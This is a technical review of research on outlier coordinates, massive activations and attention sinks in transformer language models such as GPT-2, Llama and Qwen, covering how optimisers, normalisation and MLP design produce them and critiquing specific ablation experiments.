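In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, a method they call OrthoAdam. They also tried softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator, as gpt-oss's sink term would with $c$ fixed at zero. Their version of kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values. They measure it separately for the first token and the rest, whereas He and colleagues' measure pools all tokens, so a massive activation can look like a rogue dimension. The table gives the results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters.

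| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

Changing the softmax reduced outliers only at the first token, while changing the optimiser mainly reduced those at other tokens. This is good evidence that the two phenomena have partly separate causes, at least in this design. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of other tokens at 170, and only combining it with softmax-1 brought it down to 7.

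Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause of outliers, but their own ablations suggest that per-coordinate gains can produce them without Adam. The models in the table use one gain for the whole vector. In shorter runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, this gave a kurtosis of 3, but restoring a gain for each coordinate raised it to 381 with RMSNorm and 188 with LayerNorm. Per-coordinate gains didn't have this effect in the SOAP model of He and colleagues, which also used LayerNorm.

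Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, later compared six optimisers by training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly following OLMo 2's design. For each vector near the output, they divided the largest value by the median. Muon consistently gave the lowest ratio, and Shampoo gave the highest. The Shampoo result is surprising because SOAP's rotation comes from Shampoo, and He and colleagues had found that a Shampoo-like method reduced outliers. The two studies used different model designs and measured different layers, which may explain the discrepancy. Higher learning rates raised the ratio under all six optimisers, in line with the earlier results for Adam.

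Muon matters because some developers now use it for large models. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a variant of it trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. From the running average $M$ of a weight matrix's gradient, Muon computes the update

$$(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$$

Rotating the rows of $M$ rotates the update in the same way, so Muon itself does not favour any coordinates. But developers usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam, and the normalisation layers still have gains.

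An optimiser that removes large coordinates may leave cosine similarity just as distorted, because rotating all vectors together doesn't change the angles between them. Suppose all tokens share a large component in one coordinate. A rotation that spread this component evenly over 768 coordinates would greatly lower the kurtosis but leave every cosine similarity the same. The experiments above therefore do more to explain why the distortion lines up with single coordinates than why it exists.

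### Token frequency and rescaling

Some of these coordinates make common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B's last layer, 36 out of 5,120, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. The effect is nearly constant across contexts. Even where the full model correctly favours "States", the outlier coordinates add about 5 to the logit for "the", which the remaining coordinates have to outweigh. At step 500 of training, the model already overpredicted common words with only one outlier coordinate. Outliers became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, so they seem to have taken on a tendency the model already had. In GPT-2 small, coordinate 138 also tends to be higher for common tokens.

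Qiu and colleagues propose a different function, which would apply in earlier layers too. A large value in one coordinate increases RMSNorm's denominator and so shrinks all the others. They suggest that the model uses this value to control the scale of what each block reads. The gains on these coordinates fit this idea. They can be as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so the coordinate changes the denominator but adds almost nothing to the block's input. Experiments that clip large values or replace the normalisation also support the idea.

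Frequency and rescaling can give a model a large shared component, while Adam and the gains can concentrate that component on particular coordinates. All four could operate in the same model.

### Current models

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) provides the best comparison of similarity measures, using 19 models to turn each sentence from seven datasets into a single vector. Five of the models are ordinary language models like GPT-2.

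| Model | Sentence vector | Average similarity of random pairs | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | average over tokens | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Pythia 410M | last token | 0.580 | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | last token | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | last token | 0.753 | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | last token | 0.572 | 15.0% |

GPT-2 looks by far the worst, partly because averaging over tokens exaggerates the gap. If single tokens have an average similarity $c$ and their deviations from the mean are independent, averaging $n$ of them raises the similarity to about $nc/(nc+1-c)$. With 12 tokens, GPT-2's 0.885 would become 0.989, and Qwen2.5 7B's 0.572 would become 0.94. The distortion in Qwen2.5 is still serious, since one of its 3,584 coordinates accounts for 15% of the variance.

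Parupudi also compared similarity scores with the datasets' labels. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten directions of highest variance raised cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed how cosine compared with other measures. Models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors mostly did not have this problem. Qiu and colleagues show that large coordinates persist in 2025 models such as gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, but they don't report how much these distort cosine similarity.

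### Probes, steering vectors and comparisons between layers

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain some piece of information. In principle, the probe can compensate for a rogue dimension by giving that coordinate a small weight and absorbing its mean into the bias. But researchers usually penalise large weights, which favours information in large coordinates because the probe can use it with smaller weights. Standardising each coordinate before training removes this advantage.

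A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average vector for one set of prompts from the average for another. The subtraction cancels the constant part of a rogue dimension but not its variation. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, each set has 50 prompts, and the true difference is 1 in each of the other 767 coordinates. The noise in the rogue coordinate is typically about 20, which accounts for about a third of the steering vector's squared length. Two steering vectors can therefore look similar or opposed because of noise in one coordinate. Adding that noise to the stream could also rescale the other coordinates or, in models like Qwen2.5 14B, shift the predictions toward common words.

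Researchers also use cosine similarity to judge how much a layer changes a token's vector. The residual stream carries rogue dimensions from layer to layer, so the similarity can be close to 1 even if the layer has changed all the other dimensions. A useful baseline is the similarity between one token's vector before the layer and a different token's vector after it. If the baseline is 0.88, a score of 0.95 for the same token is weak evidence of whether the layer matters.

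Standardisation is a sensible default for GPT-2, and probably for most models trained with Adam. For a model trained with Muon, subtracting the mean and removing the few directions of highest variance would be safer, since those directions may not align with individual coordinates. Comparing the next block's inputs after normalisation and gains can also help. A gain of 0.006, for example, shrinks a value of 83 to 0.5 relative to coordinates with a gain of 1. In GPT-2 small this would not reduce coordinate 138, because the gains before many of its MLPs amplify that coordinate.

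## Why GPT-2 attends to its first token

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, later tokens on average give more than half of their attention to the first token, whatever word it is. This attention sink depends on the three coordinates (138, 378 and 447) that reach extreme values at the first position. Researchers had described both the sink and the extreme values in larger models before anyone worked out how GPT-2 produces its sink.

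### First descriptions of sinks and massive activations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across sinks while trying to save memory, as they report in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A chatbot that runs for days can't store the keys and values of every earlier token, so an obvious remedy is to keep only the latest ones. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced this to 5.40. Perplexity was 5.60 when line breaks replaced the first four tokens, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is useful to it. The first few tokens can receive the unneeded attention because every later token can attend to them.

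*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks at the residual stream instead. The paper counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values it plots for a short sentence qualify. Setting the massive values to zero in one layer destroyed the model's predictions, but setting them to their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. The model therefore needs these values, although they carry almost no information about the text, and the paper describes them as fixed biases.

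LayerNorm helps turn such a value into a bias. Suppose one coordinate of GPT-2's stream is 3,000 and the other 767 are no larger than 10. The standard deviation is about 108, so LayerNorm, before applying its own gain and bias, reduces the large coordinate to 28 and the others to less than 0.15. The first token's normalised vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, and so are its key and value.

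Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the starting token in GPT-2, whereas Llama 2 7B also has them at the first full stop or line break. They also trained a GPT-2 model with one extra learned key and value in each head. This model predicted as well as the standard one, put most of its attention on the extra key and developed no massive activations. GPT-2's ordinary key bias can't replace the extra key, because it has no effect on attention.

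### A preference built into the query bias

Of the four terms in a GPT-2 attention score, Ran-Milo and colleagues single out the one in which the query bias meets the key, because it depends only on the target token $j$:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q^\top W_K\tilde{x}_j = u^\top\tilde{x}_j,\qquad u = W_K^\top b_Q$$

Each head has one fixed vector $u$ of 768 numbers. A token gets a high $\Delta_j$ if its vector is large where $u$ is large and has the same signs there. A high $\Delta_j$ raises the token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed $\Delta_j$ for all heads in the fourth to eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and the values for the first token were clearly separated from those for all other tokens.

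### From the first position vector to three large coordinates

The high value at the first token could come from the word or from its position. To isolate position, Ran-Milo and colleagues define an effective positional encoding:

$$\mathrm{EPE}_t = P[t] + \mathrm{MLP}_1(P[t])$$

Here $\mathrm{MLP}_1$ is the MLP in the first layer. The formula approximates what a position vector contributes to the residual stream after that layer, ignoring the token, attention and normalisation. For the first position, most of the result's 768 coordinates are near zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 each lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, so together they account for more than 87% of the variance.

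In almost all layers, $u$ is also largest at these coordinates, so the key that $W_K$ produces from $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ points in much the same direction as the query bias, while keys from other positions point somewhat away from it. The first MLP, the key weights and the query bias evidently adapted to one another during training.

Ran-Milo and colleagues checked the approximation by measuring how the position vector changes the first MLP's contribution when a real token is present. At the first position, this change had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with $\mathrm{EPE}_1$, but the comparison also leaves out attention and normalisation. When they included the whole first layer, the median similarity was 0.76. Both figures mostly reflect the three large coordinates, which dominate the cosine just as rogue dimensions do. This distortion matters less than usual here because the circuit depends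 on those coordinates.

### Ten measurements on 300 texts

Ran-Milo and colleagues then altered GPT-2 small while it processed 300 texts, 100 each of ordinary English, mathematics problems and code, all cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens 21 to 40 to the first token, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh layers. A token at position $t$ that spread its attention evenly would give $1/t$ of it to the first token, which averages 0.034 over these positions.

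| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position directions swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
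| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The attention sink depends heavily on the first token's position vector. When the first token receives the second position's vector instead, it gets only half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Which token it is hardly matters, since erasing the token embedding leaves the sink intact.

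The swap acts on the first MLP's output. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be that output at the first two positions, $\hat{u}_1$ and $\hat{u}_2$ the directions of the two effective encodings, and $\alpha = m_1\cdot\hat{u}_1$. The intervention exchanges the directions but keeps the size:

$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1-\alpha\hat{u}_1+\alpha\hat{u}_2,\qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2+\alpha\hat{u}_1-\alpha\hat{u}_2$$

Attention to the first token then drops to the level it would have if attention were spread evenly across tokens. As a control, Ran-Milo and colleagues repeated the operation with the directions of the raw position vectors, and almost nothing changed.

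Swapping position vectors at the input does move the sink, although this control might suggest otherwise. The control intervenes after the first MLP has already turned the first position vector into large coordinates. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the swap at the input of GPT-2 XL, using texts that repeat a single token. Before the swap, 62% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. After they swapped the first and fifth position vectors, only 1.4% of heads did, while 58% gave that much to the fifth token.

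### The sink that remains

When the query biases are set to zero, the first token still gets seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. When the key weights for the three large coordinates are set to zero, it still gets nearly eleven times that even share. So the first position vector accounts for almost all of the sink, but its path through the three coordinates to the query bias accounts for only part. Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component necessary, which is too strong if it means the sink disappears without it. They acknowledge that secondary contributors remain and leave them for future work.

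The equations suggest two explanations, neither of which has been tested. One is that $b_Q$ is only part of what all queries have in common. Write each later token's normalised vector as a shared mean $m$ plus a remainder $r_t$. Then

$$q_t = (W_Q m + b_Q) + W_Q r_t$$

and setting $b_Q$ to zero leaves $W_Q m$ in every query. LayerNorm's own learned bias is part of $m$, and after multiplication by $W_Q$ it acts exactly like a query bias. Many researchers fold LayerNorm's parameters into the next weights before they begin an analysis. Anyone who did that here and then zeroed the query bias would be removing a different vector, and could get a different number from 0.251.

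The other explanation is that the first token can draw attention without a high score because the other tokens' scores are low. LayerNorm shrinks the first token's ordinary coordinates to nearly zero, so without its three large coordinates, its key contributes little to the score. The keys at other positions tend to point away from the query bias, which gives them negative scores. If the first token scores 0 and 29 others each score −3, the first receives 41% of the attention.

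The two broadest interventions, skipping every MLP and removing every position vector, are harder to interpret because each puts GPT-2 far outside the conditions it was trained for. Without any position vectors, the first token still gets three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The causal mask could be responsible, because it still lets the first token attend only to itself.

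### Where coordinate 447 grows

In *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, Dial (2025) tracked coordinate 447, the largest, through GPT-2 small on input that began with the end-of-text token. The coordinate reaches about 3,000 at that token, and most of the growth comes from the MLP in the third layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues instead emphasise the first MLP and say that later MLPs process position similarly but more weakly.

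The two accounts are compatible if the first MLP marks the position and the third amplifies the mark. Swapping the mark after the first layer would then also change where the third layer creates its large value. But Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all the MLPs together, so their experiment does not show how much each one contributes.

Dial also scaled coordinate 447 up slightly at the first token, just after normalisation. This increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of the combinations of head and later position in the last eight layers, and scaling the coordinate down had the opposite effect. The test used one short prompt. Almost all the queries point partly toward the key direction that coordinate 447 produces, while the keys of later tokens mostly point away from it. Dial's partial explanation is that the later tokens' vectors resemble one another, often with a cosine similarity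 above 0.5. That is consistent with a large shared mean, although rogue dimensions could account for some of the similarity.

In the middle layers, the first token's key and value vectors are also much shorter than those of other tokens. Its high attention score must therefore come from the key's direction. Because the value vector is short, a head can attend to the first token while adding little to the residual stream.

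The exact size of the large coordinate seems less important. When Dial continued training the published GPT-2 with a fresh optimiser, the maximum at the first token fell from 3,000 to 1,000. He also trained a model in which a learned vector replaces the first token's vector after every layer. That vector's values stayed between −3 and 3, yet a substantial sink still formed. This makes sense under pre-norm, because LayerNorm's output depends on the relative sizes of the coordinates. His standard GPT-2 runs became unstable after about 8 billion tokens, which he thinks may be due to an error in his code, so they are a poor baseline for comparing training quality.

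### Repeating one token

GPT-2 and models with RoPE find the first position in different ways, and the difference shows up in texts that repeat a single token. Gu and colleagues compared such texts with natural text and with random sequences of tokens. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at the first token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
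| GPT-2 XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The zeros follow from RoPE, which adds nothing to the input, so every copy of the token starts with the same vector and has the same value in the first layer. The rotations can change the attention weights, but a weighted average of identical values is that same value. Attention therefore adds the same vector at every position, and the MLP's outputs are identical because its inputs are. The same argument applies to each later layer, so all the copies remain identical to the first token throughout the model.

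If no scaled score is larger than $\xi$ in either direction, the weight on any one token at position $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+(t-1)e^{-2\xi}}$$

which falls towards zero as the text gets longer. In GPT-2, by contrast, each copy has its own position vector, so the first token remains distinguishable.

The mechanism behind the sink can still be active when the score is zero. Every copy of the repeated token is identical to the first token, so every copy develops massive activations, and attention spreads across them all. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence from Llama 2. In long runs of a repeated token, the copies reach norms similar to the first token's through the same few neurons, and setting those neurons to zero lowers the norms of both the copies and the first token. The texts in that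 study begin with a start token, so the copies are not identical to a lone first token, but they become closer to it as the repetitions outweigh the beginning.

### Whether other models need a different circuit

Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that different architectures must use different circuits, but a model that lacks one part of GPT-2's circuit may keep the others and replace only the missing part.

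With $b_Q = 0$, the queries still share $W_Q m$, which can replace the query bias if it points toward the first token's key. Ran-Milo and colleagues allow for such a substitute. Dial found that raising the largest coordinate at the first token also increased attention to it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, neither of which has query biases. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in some heads the main direction of the query matrix aligns with the first token's key. Neither result shows that the shared mean replaces the missing bias. A direct test would be to remove $W_Q m$ from the queries of a model without biases and see whether the sink shrinks.

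The evidence that Llama models use a different circuit from GPT-2 is stronger for the step that identifies the first position. GPT-2 gets the position from its table of learned position embeddings. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this step in Llama models to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. The repeated-token test is consistent with this explanation, because the first token loses its special status when every later token also averages identical values.

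Two of the GPT-2 fixes do not transfer to Llama, because it has no query bias to set to zero and no first position vector to replace. Reducing the large coordinate at the first token, just before attention reads it, weakens the sink in GPT-2 and probably would in Llama 3.2 too. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that fixes may have to be specific to an architecture. Their warning therefore applies more to edits of particular weights than to edits of the residual stream.

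## Massive activations and attention sinks in Llama-style models

GPT-2's sink circuit begins with position vectors in the input and ends with query biases. Llama models have neither, but they still develop extreme values at the first token and attend to it heavily. Sun and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### How the extreme values appear and cancel

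In the first few layers, the first token's vector is no larger than the others. Then the MLP in one or two early layers adds very large values to a few of its coordinates. These values persist because each block only adds to the residual stream, and the middle blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of about the same size but opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to their usual range. The table counts layers from 1.

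| Model | Layers | Extreme values appear | Extreme values cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45 to 47, attention of layer 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | attention of layer 40 |

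The cancellation explains why Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of the models they studied. Gemma 7B is an exception to the early rise. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, all its token vectors start out long, and the first token's vector comes to stand out because the others shrink.

### How a SwiGLU block amplifies one direction

In a SwiGLU block, write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the two input weight vectors of neuron $i$, and $D_{ki}$ for the weight with which the neuron adds to coordinate $k$. The block's output at that coordinate is

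$$y_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde{x})\,(u_i\cdot\tilde{x})$$

For large positive $z$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$. If the gates of the neurons that matter are in this range, the output is approximately a quadratic form:

$$y_k\approx\tilde{x}^\top U_k\,\tilde{x},\qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, affects the result. For the coordinates with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest. Let $s$ be its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and the input. With its gain folded into the weights, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so

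$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde{x})^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Sun and colleagues print the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which must be a mistake, because it drops the square from the line before. At a width of 4,096, inputs in random directions produce $\lambda_k$ on average, while an input with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$ produces $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. The printed formula would give only $32\,\lambda_k$ for that input.

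The coordinates with massive activations share nearly the same $s$, so one input direction triggers them all, and the ratios between their activations stay close to the ratios between their $\lambda_k$.

A single neuron can produce most of this effect if its two input vectors are nearly parallel, because its output then grows roughly with the square of its input. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that neuron 7890 in the second layer of Llama 2 7B has unusually long input vectors and responds strongly only at the first token. Most of its output weight goes to a few coordinates, including 2533. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same neuron by a different method in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*.

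Mao and colleagues also checked whether the gates really are nearly linear. At the first token, they compared the gate values before and after SiLU in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, but only 0.30 in QwQ 32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. This comparison covers every neuron in the layer, so the few that produce the large values could still have nearly linear gates. Mao and colleagues also prove that the growth is quadratic without this assumption. Suppose input coordinate $c$ takes a large value $x$ while the others stay fixed. The gate of neuron $i$ opens if $g_{ic}\,x$ is positive and closes if it is negative, so the output approaches

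$$x^2\sum_{i:\;g_{ic}x>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's output weight vector. Unlike the pure quadratic form, which gives the same output for an input and its negative, this formula depends on the sign of $x$.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the relevant coordinate is 894, whose value averages about 8.8 at the first token. Mao and colleagues fed random vectors to the second layer's MLP, which produced massive activations when a vector's largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at either of two other coordinates they tried.

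Their claim that coordinate 894 controls massive activations is too strong. They overwrote it at the first token and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. Attention stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes zero. Only values of −7.5 or lower reduced it to about 0.46 and removed the massive activations. The rest of the first token's vector therefore seems to be enough to trigger the MLP unless coordinate 894 is strongly negative.

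Folding the RMSNorm gain into the weights also hides part of the amplification. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3 4B, the gain before the layer 7 MLP is larger on coordinates where the first token already has large values. The MLP therefore receives a longer vector at the first token than at other positions.

GPT-2's MLP can't amplify quadratically because each GELU neuron has only one input weight vector, and its output grows at most in proportion to its input. GPT-2's activations still reach 3,000, and Llama-style models retrained with GELU MLPs also develop massive activations, so quadratic amplification is an efficient way to produce them but not a necessary one.

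### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

An MLP applies the same function at every position, so something earlier has to turn the first token towards $s$. In Llama this can only be attention, because a word has the same embedding wherever it stands. The first token attends only to itself, so each head $h$ outputs that token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed linear map of its normalised input:

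$$\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde{x}_1)=\sum_h W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\,\tilde{x}_1=A\,\tilde{x}_1$$

RoPE doesn't rotate values, so $A$ is the same in every text. Later tokens receive a mixture of several value vectors instead. Training can shape $A$ so that it moves almost any embedding towards $s$.

Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry at the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced massive activations, depending on the model. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. Most of the entries that didn't were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in training. The entries that produced massive activations at the first position rarely did so later in a text.

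*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports a causal test in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that stops a later token from attending to anything before it, while the tokens after it attend as usual. The isolated token becomes a new sink. Since the intervention changes neither the word nor its position, this is strong evidence that having no earlier tokens to attend to is what makes the first token special.

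The paper attributes sinks to variance. Averaging many value vectors brings the result closer to their mean, whereas the first token's value vector keeps its full deviation. Amplifying a later token's deviation from the mean also turned that token into a sink, but amplifying its whole attention output by the same factor did not. Because amplifying the deviation also changes the output's direction, this experiment is equally compatible with the trigger-direction account.

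Full stops and line breaks can trigger the same MLP. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens align closely with the RMSNorm gain, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. The tokens then attend mostly to themselves in several early heads, so they pass through nearly the same linear map as the first token.

### How normalisation produces a fixed key

Take a vector of width 768 with one entry of 3,000 and 767 entries of 1. Its root mean square is

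$$\sqrt{\frac{3000^2+767}{768}}\approx 108.3$$

For a vector with one entry of 3,000 and 767 entries of 1, RMSNorm without its gain turns the 3,000 into 27.71 and each 1 into 0.009. No normalized entry can exceed $\sqrt{768}\approx27.71$, so the large entry accounts for practically the whole length. If all 767 small entries were changed to −1, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would still be 0.9998. Doubling the large entry to 6,000 would leave its normalized value at 27.71 to two decimal places.

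For the original vector, LayerNorm gives 27.69 and −0.04, so this step is almost the same in GPT-2.

The key is $W_K\tilde{x}$. If $\tilde{x}$ has one dominant coordinate, the key is roughly 27.7 times the corresponding column of $W_K$, whatever the token. If it has several, the key is a nearly fixed mixture of the corresponding columns, because the ratios between those coordinates hardly change. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same for every input, and a head can attend to that token by learning queries that point towards its key.

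Measurements support the first part of this account well. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations vary before the second layer's MLP but have cosine similarities near 1 after it. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3 4B, the first token's vector has almost the same direction across inputs and later layers after layer 7, even though the first token itself differs from text to text.

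The evidence for the queries is weaker. Sun and colleagues show a two-dimensional projection of queries and keys for one head with a sink and one without, but they made it with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances reliably. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* gives more direct evidence from the layer after the amplifying MLP in Llama 2 7B. In the heads whose query matrix aligns most closely with the first token's key, the queries of nearly all tokens have a positive score with that key.

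### Removing the massive activation from Llama 3 8B

To test whether the large values cause the sink, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* leaves out the first layer's MLP output at the first token of Llama 3 8B:

$$x_1' = x_1+\mathrm{Attn}(\tilde{x}_1)$$

With everything else in the model unchanged, the first token's vector is no more than twice as long as the others after the removal, whereas it is normally at least a hundred times as long. In the unaltered model, 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, but none of them do after the removal.

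The same change also removes what the paper calls compression. Stack the vectors of all tokens in one layer into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$. The share of the matrix's total squared size along its $j$-th direction is $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, and the entropy $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ is low when a few directions account for nearly everything. A massive activation forces it down. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

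$$p_1\ge\frac{M}{M+R}$$

If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 999 tokens' vectors each have length 1, a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total squared length. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 after the removal.

We can learn little from this result about the other 999 tokens, because one very long row lowers the entropy even if the other rows stay just as varied. The paper therefore needs separate evidence for its larger proposal that middle layers compress information about the text. It offers some by showing that classifiers trained on middle layers do better than those trained on early or late ones.

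The link to sinks is also weaker than the Llama 3 8B result suggests. Across six models, the layer-to-layer change in the first token's length correlates at −0.9 with the change in entropy, but at only 0.58 with the change in the share of heads that have a sink. The paper reports that in some models, sinks persist after the removal.

### Sinks without massive activations

Removing an MLP's output changes both the direction and the size of the first token's vector, so it cannot show that attention depends on the size. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) raise this objection to such interventions in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* and instead examine what purpose the large values serve during training.

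Training adjusts a model by sending gradients backwards through its computations. If $G_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $j$ is

$$\sum_{t\ge j} a_{t,j}\,G_t$$

During backpropagation, a token that receives much attention collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it. Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient at the input to attention is typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. RMSNorm divides its input by the input's size, and it shrinks the gradient by roughly the same factor during backpropagation. A first-token vector with a very large norm therefore reduces the concentrated gradient before it reaches earlier layers.

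If this is why massive activations develop, weakening the gradient by other means should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 0.3 billion parameters, leaving the forward formula unchanged but reducing the gradients of short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. The model still had substantial sinks, but its first-token vectors were much shorter than the baseline's.

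Sun and colleagues also obtained sinks with far smaller extreme values by retraining models with different normalisation. This is compatible with the removal test because Llama 3 8B learned to mark its first token with massive activations, so removing them after training disables the sinks that rely on them. A model that never develops them can learn to distinguish the first token in another way.

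### Where the route matches GPT-2's

| Step | GPT-2 small | Llama 2 7B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What distinguishes the first token | its position vector | attending only to itself | no |
| Where the large values arise | MLPs of layers 1 and 3 | MLP of layer 2 | yes |
| How the MLP's output grows with its input | at most linearly | roughly quadratically | no |
| How the values reach later layers | residual stream | residual stream | yes |
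| Result of normalisation | nearly fixed vector | nearly fixed vector | yes |
| Why queries favour its key | query bias and other contributors | learned alignment without a bias | partly |

The steps after the MLP match in both models and depend on pre-norm, which both use. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that different architectures use different circuits, so their inference holds for how each model detects the first position, but much less for the steps between the early MLP and the key.

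GPT-2's first token also attends only to itself, but in GPT-2 this isolation alone doesn't create a sink. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the second position's vector, its sink almost vanished even though the token was still isolated. Isolation may still contribute a little, because the first token kept more than an even share of attention when they removed all the position vectors.

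## What happens to sinks and massive activations when one component is changed

GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B differ in position encoding, MLP, normalisation and head size all at once, so comparing their circuits can't show which difference matters for sinks. Two teams have trained models from scratch and changed one component at a time. Gu and colleagues used Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and 5 billion tokens. Sun and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model and, by their account, 100 billion tokens. (Their list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which makes 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

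### Two ways of counting sinks

Both teams report the share of heads that have a sink. For each head, Gu and colleagues average the attention that the first token receives over a text of $T$ = 64 tokens, and count the head if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,1} > 0.3$$

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07. Sun and colleagues use the same length and threshold, but count a head if any token in the first half of the text reaches the threshold:

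$$\max_{k\le T/2}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,k} > 0.3$$

On the same model, the second measure is always at least as high as the first, because it also counts sinks at full stops and line breaks. The two baselines, 18.18% and 46.0%, also come from models of very different size trained on different data, so only comparisons within one team's runs are informative.

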